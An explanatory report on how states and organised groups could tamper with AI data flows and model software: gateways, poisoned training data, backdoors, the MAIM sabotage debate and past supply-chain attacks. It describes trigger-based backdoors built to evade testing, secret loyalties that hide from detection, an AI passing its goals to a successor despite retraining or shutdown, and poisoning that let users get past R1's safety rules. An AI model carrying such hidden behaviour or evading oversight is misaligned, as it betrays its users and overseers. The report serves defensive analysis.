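# State and organised attacks on AI infrastructure: interfering with data flows and model software

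## How AI models are served, connected and updated

An attack on AI infrastructure interferes with the machines, networks and software that an AI model needs to run. The attacker changes what reaches the model, what comes back from it, or the model itself, rather than talking it into misbehaving. Guan (2026) observes in *AEX* that most users of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots and assistants, reach them as a remote service rather than running them on their own machines. A request from a ministry or a bank therefore crosses equipment belonging to several other companies, and the model that answers it depends on code written by many more people.

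Such an attacker can interfere with the data flow or the model software. The data flow is anything that passes between a model and the outside world, such as prompts, answers, search results and web pages. The model software consists of the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the code that trains, loads, serves and updates them.

Stealing a model's weights to run them elsewhere is different from interfering with the model, because the owner's copy keeps working as before. Using an AI system to write malware or pick targets is also different, because the system works as its makers built it and the victim is somebody else. These acts can overlap with interference, since a thief can rehearse an attack on the stolen copy before tampering with the original.

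### One request, step by step

Suppose an official in a trade ministry asks an AI agent whether a supplier appears on a foreign government's online sanctions list. An agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The program runs on the official's laptop and connects through a gateway to the model, which runs in its provider's data centre.

The agent first assembles the request from the official's question, some standing instructions, any attached files and a list of tools available to the model. All of this is plain text on the laptop, open to anyone who controls the laptop. The agent then opens an encrypted connection to the gateway using TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web browsing. Under the current standard, *RFC 9846* (2026) from the IETF, which maintains the internet's technical rules, the server proves its identity and only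 the two endpoints of the connection can see the data. The standard does not hide the data's length, so an internet company or intelligence service tapping the cable can tell roughly how much data is sent, as well as which machines are communicating and when. It cannot read the question, and any change it makes to the encrypted data causes an error at the other end, but it can still cut the connection. To do more, it would have to break into one of the endpoints or obtain a false certificate and pose as the gateway.

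A gateway (also router or relay) is a service that receives requests from users and forwards them to one or more model providers. For each request, it checks the caller's credential, picks one of its operator's accounts with a provider, attaches the secret key for that account, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage for billing (Xie, Wu and colleagues, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). Organisations like gateways because one address and one bill cover many providers. Their use is widespread. *New API*, a free template for setting up a gateway, has had 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

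The laptop's encrypted connection ends at the gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, handles it as plain text, and encrypts it again on a second connection to the provider. Both connections meet the TLS standard, but TLS protects data from everyone except the two endpoints, and the gateway is an endpoint of both connections. Anyone with access to the inside of the gateway can therefore read the request.

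In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone secretly reads or alters traffic between two parties who believe they are talking directly. A gateway sits between the user and the model by design. Its operator, or an intruder who has taken it over, can read the official's question, the attached files and any passwords in the traffic, and can rewrite the request or the answer. The gateway also routes each request to a model, so a dishonest operator can substitute a cheaper model and return a normal-looking reply, as *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out.

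In principle, the provider could put a cryptographic signature on each answer, so that the gateway could still read the text but could not alter it without invalidating the signature. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces any such protection between the customer and the model, and they caught some gateways exploiting this. Attestation, a cryptographic proof from hardware about which software is running on it, is another way to limit what a gateway operator can do. Both methods must allow for legitimate changes. Guan lists intermediaries that fill in default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy text or redact parts of answers, often because the customer wants them to, so a changed request does not by itself prove an attack.

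The second encrypted connection ends at the provider, where the request may pass through further forwarding and logging programs before it reaches the inference server, the machine and program that run a trained model to answer requests. The server holds the weights in memory and computes the answer piece by piece. It ordinarily needs readable text to do this, so whoever controls the provider's systems can read everything and change anything, including the weights. Keeping out the most capable states would take a specially designed data centre. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design from an American research organisation, calls for strictly separated systems and one-way data links, which would limit connectivity and keep the software fixed. A commercial service open to the public internet could hardly operate under these restrictions.

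The model has no copy of the sanctions list, so it replies with a tool call, a structured instruction for a program to do something such as run a command or fetch a page. *How tool use works*, documentation from Claude's developer Anthropic, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model names a tool and supplies the details, in this case a web address. The agent program runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request, along with the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

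The tool call travels back through the gateway, and the agent carries out whatever arrives, even if it was altered on the way. An altered address sends the agent to the wrong page. If the agent can also run commands on the laptop, as coding agents usually can, a single altered command runs with all the user's permissions, as Xie and colleagues stress. The agent also resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the gateway can read and edit all of it again.

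Who can tamper with the web page depends on which computer fetches it. If the laptop fetches it, the page's text goes to the model inside the next request, and the gateway can remove a name from the sanctions list before the text reaches the model. Some providers fetch pages themselves. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a service in which the text goes from the website into the model's working context on the provider's side and reaches a gateway only afterwards. The provider may also use a stored copy that no longer matches the live page.

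In both cases, the connection to the website is encrypted, which shows that the page came from that site's server. But the site's owner, or someone who has broken into the site, can still put false or hostile content on the page. Anthropic warns that a model handling untrusted pages alongside sensitive data may leak the data. Its fetch tool only accepts addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so that a hostile page cannot get the model to send out secrets by fetching a made-up address that contains them.

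Finally, the model's answer that the supplier is not on the list returns through the provider's systems and the gateway to the laptop. The gateway could delete the word "not", and the official would still see a valid encrypted connection and a fluent answer. The interface gives customers little direct evidence that an answer belongs to the request they sent.

### From training data to update

An attacker can tamper with the model software during training, months before a user types anything. Developers gather text and code as training data, much of it from public websites, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts that data well. A later stage, called post-training, uses smaller and mostly private sets of examples to shape how the model behaves.

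Someone who plants material in a model's public or private training data can try to give the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that inserts flaws into software only when it recognises a US government project. Poisoning public data requires no access to the developer, but the attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning private data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters first.

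Training produces files that hold billions of numbers, called weights. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts conventional malware, which adds instructions that a scanner or an engineer can find, with a poisoned model, whose behaviour changes without any added code. Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude damage to the weights shows up quickly because developers save copies at intervals during training and record how well each performs. They worry more that an attacker will train a poisoned version separately and replace the real one with it. To guard against this, they recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does.

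A company that keeps its weights private loads them on its own servers. An organisation that runs an openly published model usually downloads it from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where outside developers post models. The download often contains more than weights, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the other parts an attacker could use. Loading scripts run as soon as someone opens the model, and some file formats allow hidden commands that also run at that point. Adapters are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so checking those weights would not reveal a malicious adapter. A tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, can change how the model receives a dangerous phrase.

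The serving code then loads the weights and answers requests. It relies on dependencies, which are software packages, usually written by others, that a program needs to run. Those packages have dependencies of their own. In December 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called *torchtriton* to the main public registry for the Python programming language. It imitated a component of PyTorch, a toolkit that many AI developers use, and stole data from the machines that installed it. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University cyber security centre, recounts the case and explains that such attacks spread easily because build systems commonly download packages from public registries, often through automatic updates that nobody monitors.

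A build system is the set of machines that turns source code and dependencies into a finished program. An intruder there can add code that appears in none of the files the programmers review. After the build, the publisher uses a private key to attach a cryptographic signature to the program, a step called code signing. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who issued the file and whether it has changed since it was signed. This check detects a file altered on a download site, but it can't detect tampering before the signature, because the publisher signs the file without knowing it has been altered.

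One remedy for that is the reproducible build, in which outsiders compile the same source code and confirm that they get an identical file. Model weights have no cheap equivalent, because few people can afford to repeat a large training run just to check the result.

Each update goes through the whole sequence again, and it can deliver a tampered version as quickly as it fixes known flaws. With a hosted model, the customer installs nothing. The provider changes the weights or the serving code on its own machines, and the ministry's agent keeps sending requests to the same address. Few organisations can see far up this chain. At a workshop for a study by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain, though the accompanying survey reached only 18 people.

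### Where an attacker could act

Information security classifies harms by three properties, and Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example for each. Confidentiality means that information stays secret, and a thief breaches it by copying a model's weights. Integrity means that systems and data stay authentic and uncorrupted, and a backdoor in a leading model breaches it. Availability means that a system works when people need it, and an attacker breaches it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. They think integrity gets the least attention because outages cost a provider money immediately, while a corrupted model may not.

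Interference mainly affects integrity and availability. Reading traffic is a related threat, because an attacker in a position to alter a prompt can nearly always read it too.

| Point of attack | Confidentiality: what the attacker could read | Integrity: what the attacker could change | Availability: what the attacker could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network between two machines | Addresses, timing and size of encrypted traffic | Nothing inside it, without a false certificate or control of an endpoint | The connection |
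| Gateway | Prompts, files, passwords, answers | Requests, tool calls, answers, choice of model | All requests through it |
| Fetched website | Which pages the agent or provider requests | The text that the model reads | Access to the page |
| Inference server | All requests, and the weights | Answers, and the weights in use | The service for every customer |
| Training data | Little, if the data is public | What the model learns, including backdoors | Little directly |
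| Model hub or dependency | Whatever the downloaded code can reach | Weights, loading scripts, serving code | Installations that need the file |
| Build and update system | Source code, perhaps signing keys | Every copy that customers install | Every copy, through a broken release |

### What makes an attacker well-resourced

Money, patience, access to networks or suppliers, and a stock of undisclosed software flaws separate a well-resourced attacker from an ordinary one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), quantifies most of these on a five-step scale. The lowest step is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The third is about ten experienced professionals with several months, $1 million and attack infrastructure already in place, which describes well-known criminal groups. An organised group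 at the third step or above can reasonably count as well-resourced.

States begin at the fourth step, where a single operation has around 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. They also have legal cover and can intercept communications infrastructure, advantages that criminals cannot buy. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 such operations a year. The fifth step, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

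The undisclosed flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired, are called zero-days. Even states hold a limited number. Using one risks exposing it, and Banerjee and Aarne note that a government may choose not to use one on a less important target.

Some routes require fewer resources. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible at all five steps, even for the lone amateur. They were judging the theft of research secrets, not tampering, but the attacker gets in the same way. An amateur can publish a malicious package and take whichever victims install it, while an intelligence agency with a year to work can first choose a target, such as a ministry, and then look for the package, gateway or employee that leads there.

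## Who might interfere, and why: the theoretical threat models

Banerjee and Aarne group what an attacker can do once inside an AI system by purpose. Model sabotage makes a model worse at its work, which helps an attacker who wants a rival to fall behind. If the attacker wants the rival to keep trusting the model, model subversion is more useful, because it makes the model serve the attacker while appearing to work normally.

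### What an attacker might want from a model

A saboteur could make a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or so inefficient that it costs too much to run. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice such changes because they routinely measure these things. They also doubt that any state would spend heavily on such an attack yet. States have usually aimed sabotage at weapons programmes or critical infrastructure, as when the Stuxnet program damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they saw no urgent race between the United States and China and thought AI was not yet instrumental to building weapons.

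*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the data centres that train and serve military AI with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. A rival could attack them with missiles, through cyberattacks or through their suppliers. The rival might also want to hold back a civilian industry that depends on AI for research. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that, in an arms race, states would plant bugs in training software simply to slow a competitor.

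In the crudest form of subversion, an attacker trains a model to favour one political side, such as the Chinese Communist Party. The bias appears whenever the subject comes up, so testers can find it by repeatedly asking sensitive questions. Removing it is harder, because developers struggle to trace it to particular documents in the enormous training data, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

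A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that passes its tests but fails to engage any target carrying a certain visual marker. An attacker can reduce the chance of discovery by requiring two conditions that the developer's testers are unlikely to combine, such as code written in an American style and the name of a particular company. A government with a spy inside the target organisation could instead have the spy put a secret trigger word in the target's files for the model to read.

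The most sophisticated form of subversion is a secret loyalty. A model with one can work out how to advance the attacker's interests in any situation, so it needs no trigger, and it can adapt its behaviour to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most serious long-term threat, although they judged that models at the time could not yet scheme on anyone's behalf. In their account, the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty depends mainly on the model's abilities. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a simple bias but lead a stronger one to begin forming a long-term plan.

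An outsider may not be able to build a secret loyalty into a model, because doing so may require more precise changes in behaviour than poisoned public data can reliably produce. A state that wanted this kind of influence would therefore probably need to recruit one of the developer's employees or break into its systems.

### Who would gain

Banerjee and Aarne compare possible attackers by their motives, their likely routes and what they stand to lose.

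| Attacker | Motive | Likely route | What might hold it back | Judgement of Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Military or economic advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Network intrusion, recruited employees, suppliers | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation | Most likely |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct access to training systems and data | Prosecution | Moderately likely |
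| Terrorist group | Political aims, weakening US forces | Poisoned public data | Small budget, limited skill, retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |
| AI system with goals its makers did not intend | Passing those goals to its successor | Access it already has as a coding or research assistant | Retraining or shutdown | Not capable when they wrote, but perhaps soon |
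| Criminal group | Money | Poisoned data that skews financial advice | Poor returns for the effort | Unlikely |

States rank first because they have strong incentives, large resources and a record of similar operations. Their main worry is that investigators will trace the attack to them, but this may deter them less than it seems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by RAND, the security company Irregular and others, notes that the US government usually works out who carried out a major cyber operation. Proving it in public is harder, so the culprit can deny it. The US government has also never made clear how it would respond to an attack on a private AI company.

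Gekker and colleagues consulted industry leaders, officials and specialists, who placed a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities in AI security. The strategy would include a largely secret plan for how the government would respond to theft or sabotage, and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge one drawback, which is that a government that publicly names AI systems as strategic assets also tells its adversaries which targets are worth attacking.

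The insider category includes an AI supplier's own executives, whom Banerjee and Aarne consider possible attackers. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. They cite Volkswagen as one precedent for unchecked corporate power. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A backdoor that an AI company installed in its own model would work in much the same way.

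Code signing gives no protection when a model is corrupted inside the supplier, because the supplier would sign the corrupted model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. The law may not deter an insider either. American espionage law clearly covers an employee who subverts a model for a foreign government. But as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested the computer-crime law against an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model for other reasons.

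Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because tampering with a model takes great skill and pays worse than ransomware or theft. They do consider one scheme in which an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model favours certain shares, buys those shares, and waits for investors to follow the model's advice. But the attacker can't predict how much the model will move the market, has to time the purchase to fit the attack, and may catch a regulator's attention.

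This reasoning is persuasive for the weights but much less so for the data flow. A gateway operator who charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one makes money on every request, without needing to understand how either model works. An intruder who can read the traffic can collect passwords and sell them. Criminals are therefore likely to attack the connections around a model, even if few of them ever try to corrupt the model itself.

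### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

The best-known argument that states would attack rivals' AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that great powers would disable a threatening project before they let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), stressing that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

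The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. It could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely path is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, speeding up their own improvement.

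Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and they thought it could very likely steal an American model. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make things, which could take years. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a country gains little by reaching some threshold a week early, because the advantage depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. Defenders of MAIM agree, but reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap.

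A state that expects a rival to dominate it will attack only if it prefers the risk of war to being dominated. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide to accept the risk of American superintelligence instead. Governments also treat training a model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to shift as officials understand the stakes. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

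On the evidence so far, fear of superintelligence seems to give Beijing only a weak motive to sabotage American AI projects. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. That could change quickly.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would work because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that includes cyberattacks, model poisoning and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. A state could begin by quietly spoiling a training run and use physical force only if that failed.

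Wildeford and Delaney reply that the victim could rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a plan to stop AI development by force can work only if progress must pass through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and if interrupting it prevents what comes after.

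*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, examines whether outsiders could detect that stage. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also happen in any of a dozen or more laboratories, and faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying may itself raise tensions, since an agent sent to watch a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

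Misjudging a rival's AI project in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and act too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. The AI Frontiers essay argues that governments are unlikely to do this accurately and in time. Attacks could then harm ordinary customers who have no part in the race.

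Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would bring these dangers, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They propose inspections and other forms of verification to reduce the risk of error. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. This is a reasonable defence of their recommendations, but the prediction remains uncertain because states that can't see what their rivals are doing may attack too early or not at all.

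Even a believable threat might not change a rival's plans. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it destroyed, so a determined government might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such a government would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

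Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, only a series of small advances, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as the line that no state may cross. They argue that even a vague line can deter, since nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the United States has never defined exactly what would trigger retaliation.

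The two sides also disagree about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, so a victim would not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the prospect of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who destroys it, so MAIM does not depend on punishment.

That answer is harder to reconcile with the rest of their proposal, in which a state starts with mild sabotage to signal its discomfort. Repeated training failures will warn a developer only if it realises that somebody caused them and can guess who, so a state sending a warning has reason to let the victim notice. A state that wants to subvert a model has every reason to stay hidden, and participants in the MAIM debate have said little about that case.

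Participants in the debate also give conflicting advice about security. Supporters of MAIM want each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable to the other, so they warn against protecting them so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack, while the United States hides, disperses and hardens its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. The dispute is about a few projects at the forefront of development, so it gives a bank or a ministry no reason to leave its own AI systems exposed.

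### Does it still take a state?

RAND's 2024 report on model theft, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the five-step scale of attackers that RAND now applies to the theft of research secrets. The report also sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop attackers at the corresponding step. Banerjee and Aarne complain that no equivalent framework exists for integrity, and Gekker and colleagues say the field still lacks agreed security standards for AI systems.

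The scale assumes that a sophisticated attack takes skilled people and a lot of money. By early 2026 AI systems were already doing some of the skilled work. In February the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks, because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One developer had reported an attacker who automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, but people still made the critical decisions.

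Single steps of an attack were easier to automate. Bengio and colleagues report that, in laboratory tests, AI systems could search computer networks for weaknesses on their own. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real-world software, as well as some that nobody had planted. But finding flaws is only part of an intrusion, and at that time nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world.

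Providers try to block customers who use their models for attacks. Attackers can avoid these controls by running an openly published model on their own machines, if one is capable enough for the attack.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that AI tools might let many moderately skilled groups carry out attacks that once needed a state's resources, and that the total danger could rise even if each attack remained less sophisticated than a state's. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Which side gains more will depend partly on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

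If attackers gain more, resources will matter less for breaking into a network, but they will still matter for other parts of an operation. A capable model does not give its user access to a telephone company's cables, protection from prosecution, or an employee who has spent two years earning a developer's trust. An attacker who wants to read a rival's traffic on a large scale, or place an agent among the people who train a model, will probably still need a government's support.

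### Whether tampering with a model would work

An intruder in a developer's network still has to change the model in a useful way without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established whether this is feasible in practice. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some experts expect that more capable models could pursue more sophisticated objectives that testers would struggle to find, which might give a small group secret influence over very powerful systems. Others believe security measures will be enough to prevent this.

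Banerjee and Aarne cite one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, which helped users get past the model's safety rules and obtain answers it should have refused. One person did this alone, so at least the crudest tampering is possible without a state's resources. Making a model that secretly works for a foreign government while passing its owner's tests would be much harder, and this case doesn't show that anyone can do it.

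Theory can't settle how often such attacks happen either. The ranking of likely attackers is based on judgements about motive, not on a count of attempts. A count would also miss the attacks that worked best, because a successful subversion causes no outage and leaves no ransom note. The argument about superintelligence concerns a situation that no government has yet faced, but states have had decades of opportunities to tamper with their rivals' communications and software. How they used those opportunities is better evidence of how far they are willing to go.

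## State interception and software sabotage before today's AI

Iran, the United States, Britain, China and Russia appear in well-documented cases of intercepted traffic or corrupted software. Governments have rarely admitted to such operations, so investigators' confidence about who was responsible varies widely between cases.

### Reading and redirecting traffic

On an encrypted connection, a website proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted company confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created at least 531 false certificates. One was valid for every Google site. Anyone who held it and could redirect a user's traffic could pose as Google, decrypt the user's email, and forward it to the real Google over a second connection.

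DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public about the attack. In late August a user in Iran complained on a Google help forum that the Chrome browser was rejecting Gmail's certificate. Google, which makes Chrome, had built into it a short list of the companies allowed to vouch for Google's sites. DigiNotar was not on the list. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate without a warning.

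Browsers often ask the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and these queries recorded which internet addresses had encountered the false certificate. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. A hacker claimed the break-in and said he had acted alone. He could have broken into DigiNotar alone, but it is hard to see how he could have redirected email traffic across a whole country without help from its network operators. The Iranian state is therefore the most likely culprit, though nobody has publicly proved it. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

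American and British intelligence agencies found a way to read Google's traffic without a false certificate. Google encrypted each user's connection as far as the edge of its own network, but sent data between its data centres unencrypted over private fibre-optic lines. In October 2013 Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the *Washington Post* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from these lines and from those between Yahoo's data centres. Their evidence came from NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, one of which recorded more than 181 million items sent to NSA headquarters in 30 days.

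The documents describe the agencies copying data and do not show that either one altered anything. Google learned of the tapping from the press and soon encrypted the lines. Without the leak, it might never have found out, because an agency can copy the light in a cable without disturbing the signal.

Someone with control of an unencrypted connection can change the data as well as read it. In March 2015 a system on China's international links did this to traffic for Baidu, the country's largest search company. Many websites load small scripts from Baidu to show advertisements or count visitors. When somebody outside China opened such a site, the system replaced Baidu's script with a malicious one in about 1.75% of the requests it examined. The new script made the visitor's browser repeatedly request pages from GreatFire, a group that helps people in China reach blocked websites, and later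 from GitHub, a site for sharing code where GreatFire kept copies of its material. The combined traffic disrupted GitHub for days.

Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, named the system the Great Cannon. They traced the altered replies to the same network links as China's censorship filter, found similarities in how the two systems worked, and concluded that the Chinese government was probably responsible. They also warned that, with a small change, the operators could send malicious code to one chosen person instead of using thousands of strangers to create a flood of traffic. Such an attack might have gone unnoticed for longer than the flood, which was obvious within days.

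An attack on Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, targeted selected users through the program's updater. The updater asks the project's website where to find the latest version, then downloads and runs it. According to the maintainer's statement, reproduced in *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a bulletin from the French security response team CERT-Renater, the attackers broke into the company hosting the website and left the project's code unchanged. From June 2025, they could redirect chosen users' requests to their own servers, which supplied a malicious update. Older versions of the updater did not properly check who had issued the file.

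The hosting company unknowingly locked the attackers out of the server on 2 September, when it installed routine updates. But the attackers had already copied passwords for the company's internal services, and could use them to keep redirecting traffic until the company changed them in early December. The maintainer released a fix on 9 December, after security experts reported the hijacking, and described the full incident in February 2026. The new updater checks the signature on each download and stops if the check fails.

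Very few users received the malicious update. *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, identified about a dozen targeted machines. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. Kaspersky can see only computers that run its products, so the true number may be higher. Between July and October the attackers changed their malware and the way they delivered it about once a month, so details of one infection were little help in finding the next.

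The maintainer of Notepad++ reported that several independent researchers suspected a Chinese state-sponsored group of the attack. The American security company Rapid7 linked the malware to Lotus Blossom, a group known for spying on governments and telecommunications companies in Southeast Asia. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese Lotus Blossom APT linked to Notepad++ supply-chain attack* notes that Rapid7 made this link with moderate confidence. The choice of victims fits espionage far better than crime, but it does not establish that a particular government was responsible.

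### Corrupting software before it reaches the user

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors large computer networks. Intruders entered the company's network in September 2019 and reached the system that builds Orion. There they installed a tool that waited for a build to start, replaced a source file with a tampered version, and restored the original when the build ended a few minutes later. Programmers who reviewed the stored code therefore saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the tampered program and began sending it to customers in March 2020, so checking the signature would not have helped them.

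This was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by compromising software or a service that the target trusts. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the update, which waited for as long as two weeks before opening a hidden way into their networks. The intruders used it against only a small fraction of them. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had penetrated further.

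The operation was discovered in December 2020 because one victim, the security company FireEye, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's login. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for about 15 months and inside some customers for up to nine. In April 2021 the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Russia denied it.

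An attacker can sabotage software by becoming one of its trusted maintainers, as happened with XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer had maintained the tools for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements, while other unknown accounts pressed the tired volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor.

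The attack targeted the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. That program does not need XZ Utils, but some Linux versions had modified it so that it indirectly loaded part of XZ Utils. The malicious code would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the server without logging in. It was disguised among test files, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that other programmers were likely to read.

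Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March, about five weeks after the release. He had noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power. The tampered version had reached several test editions of Linux but few of the stable ones that organisations run on important servers, and nobody has reported a victim. If it had stayed hidden for a few more months, it would probably have spread to many of those servers. Many researchers think the operation's patience suggests that a state was behind it, but no government has named one, and nobody has identified the person behind Jia Tan.

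### Fast16: falsifying an engineer's calculations

The makers of the sabotage software fast16 wanted a program to give wrong answers while its users went on trusting it, whereas the SolarWinds attackers, and apparently Jia Tan, wanted access to networks. *fast16* (2026), from the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, first described it in April 2026, although the software's main parts date from the summer of 2005.

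Fast16 has two main components, a carrier program and a driver. The carrier spreads Fast16 from one Windows computer to another and installs the driver, which is software that runs in the core of the operating system. The driver intercepts data as it is read from the disk. When a user opens a program, the driver inspects the program's code before it reaches memory and can alter it.

The driver checks only programs that carry a marker from an Intel compiler. It compares their code with a table of 101 rules, each describing a short pattern of machine instructions. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) explains that when a rule matches, the driver either locates a certain value in the program or makes the program jump to code that the attackers have added. Most of the added code that SentinelOne examined was standard code for taking control of a program, but one long block scaled the numbers in three lists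 that the host program was using, which changed the results.

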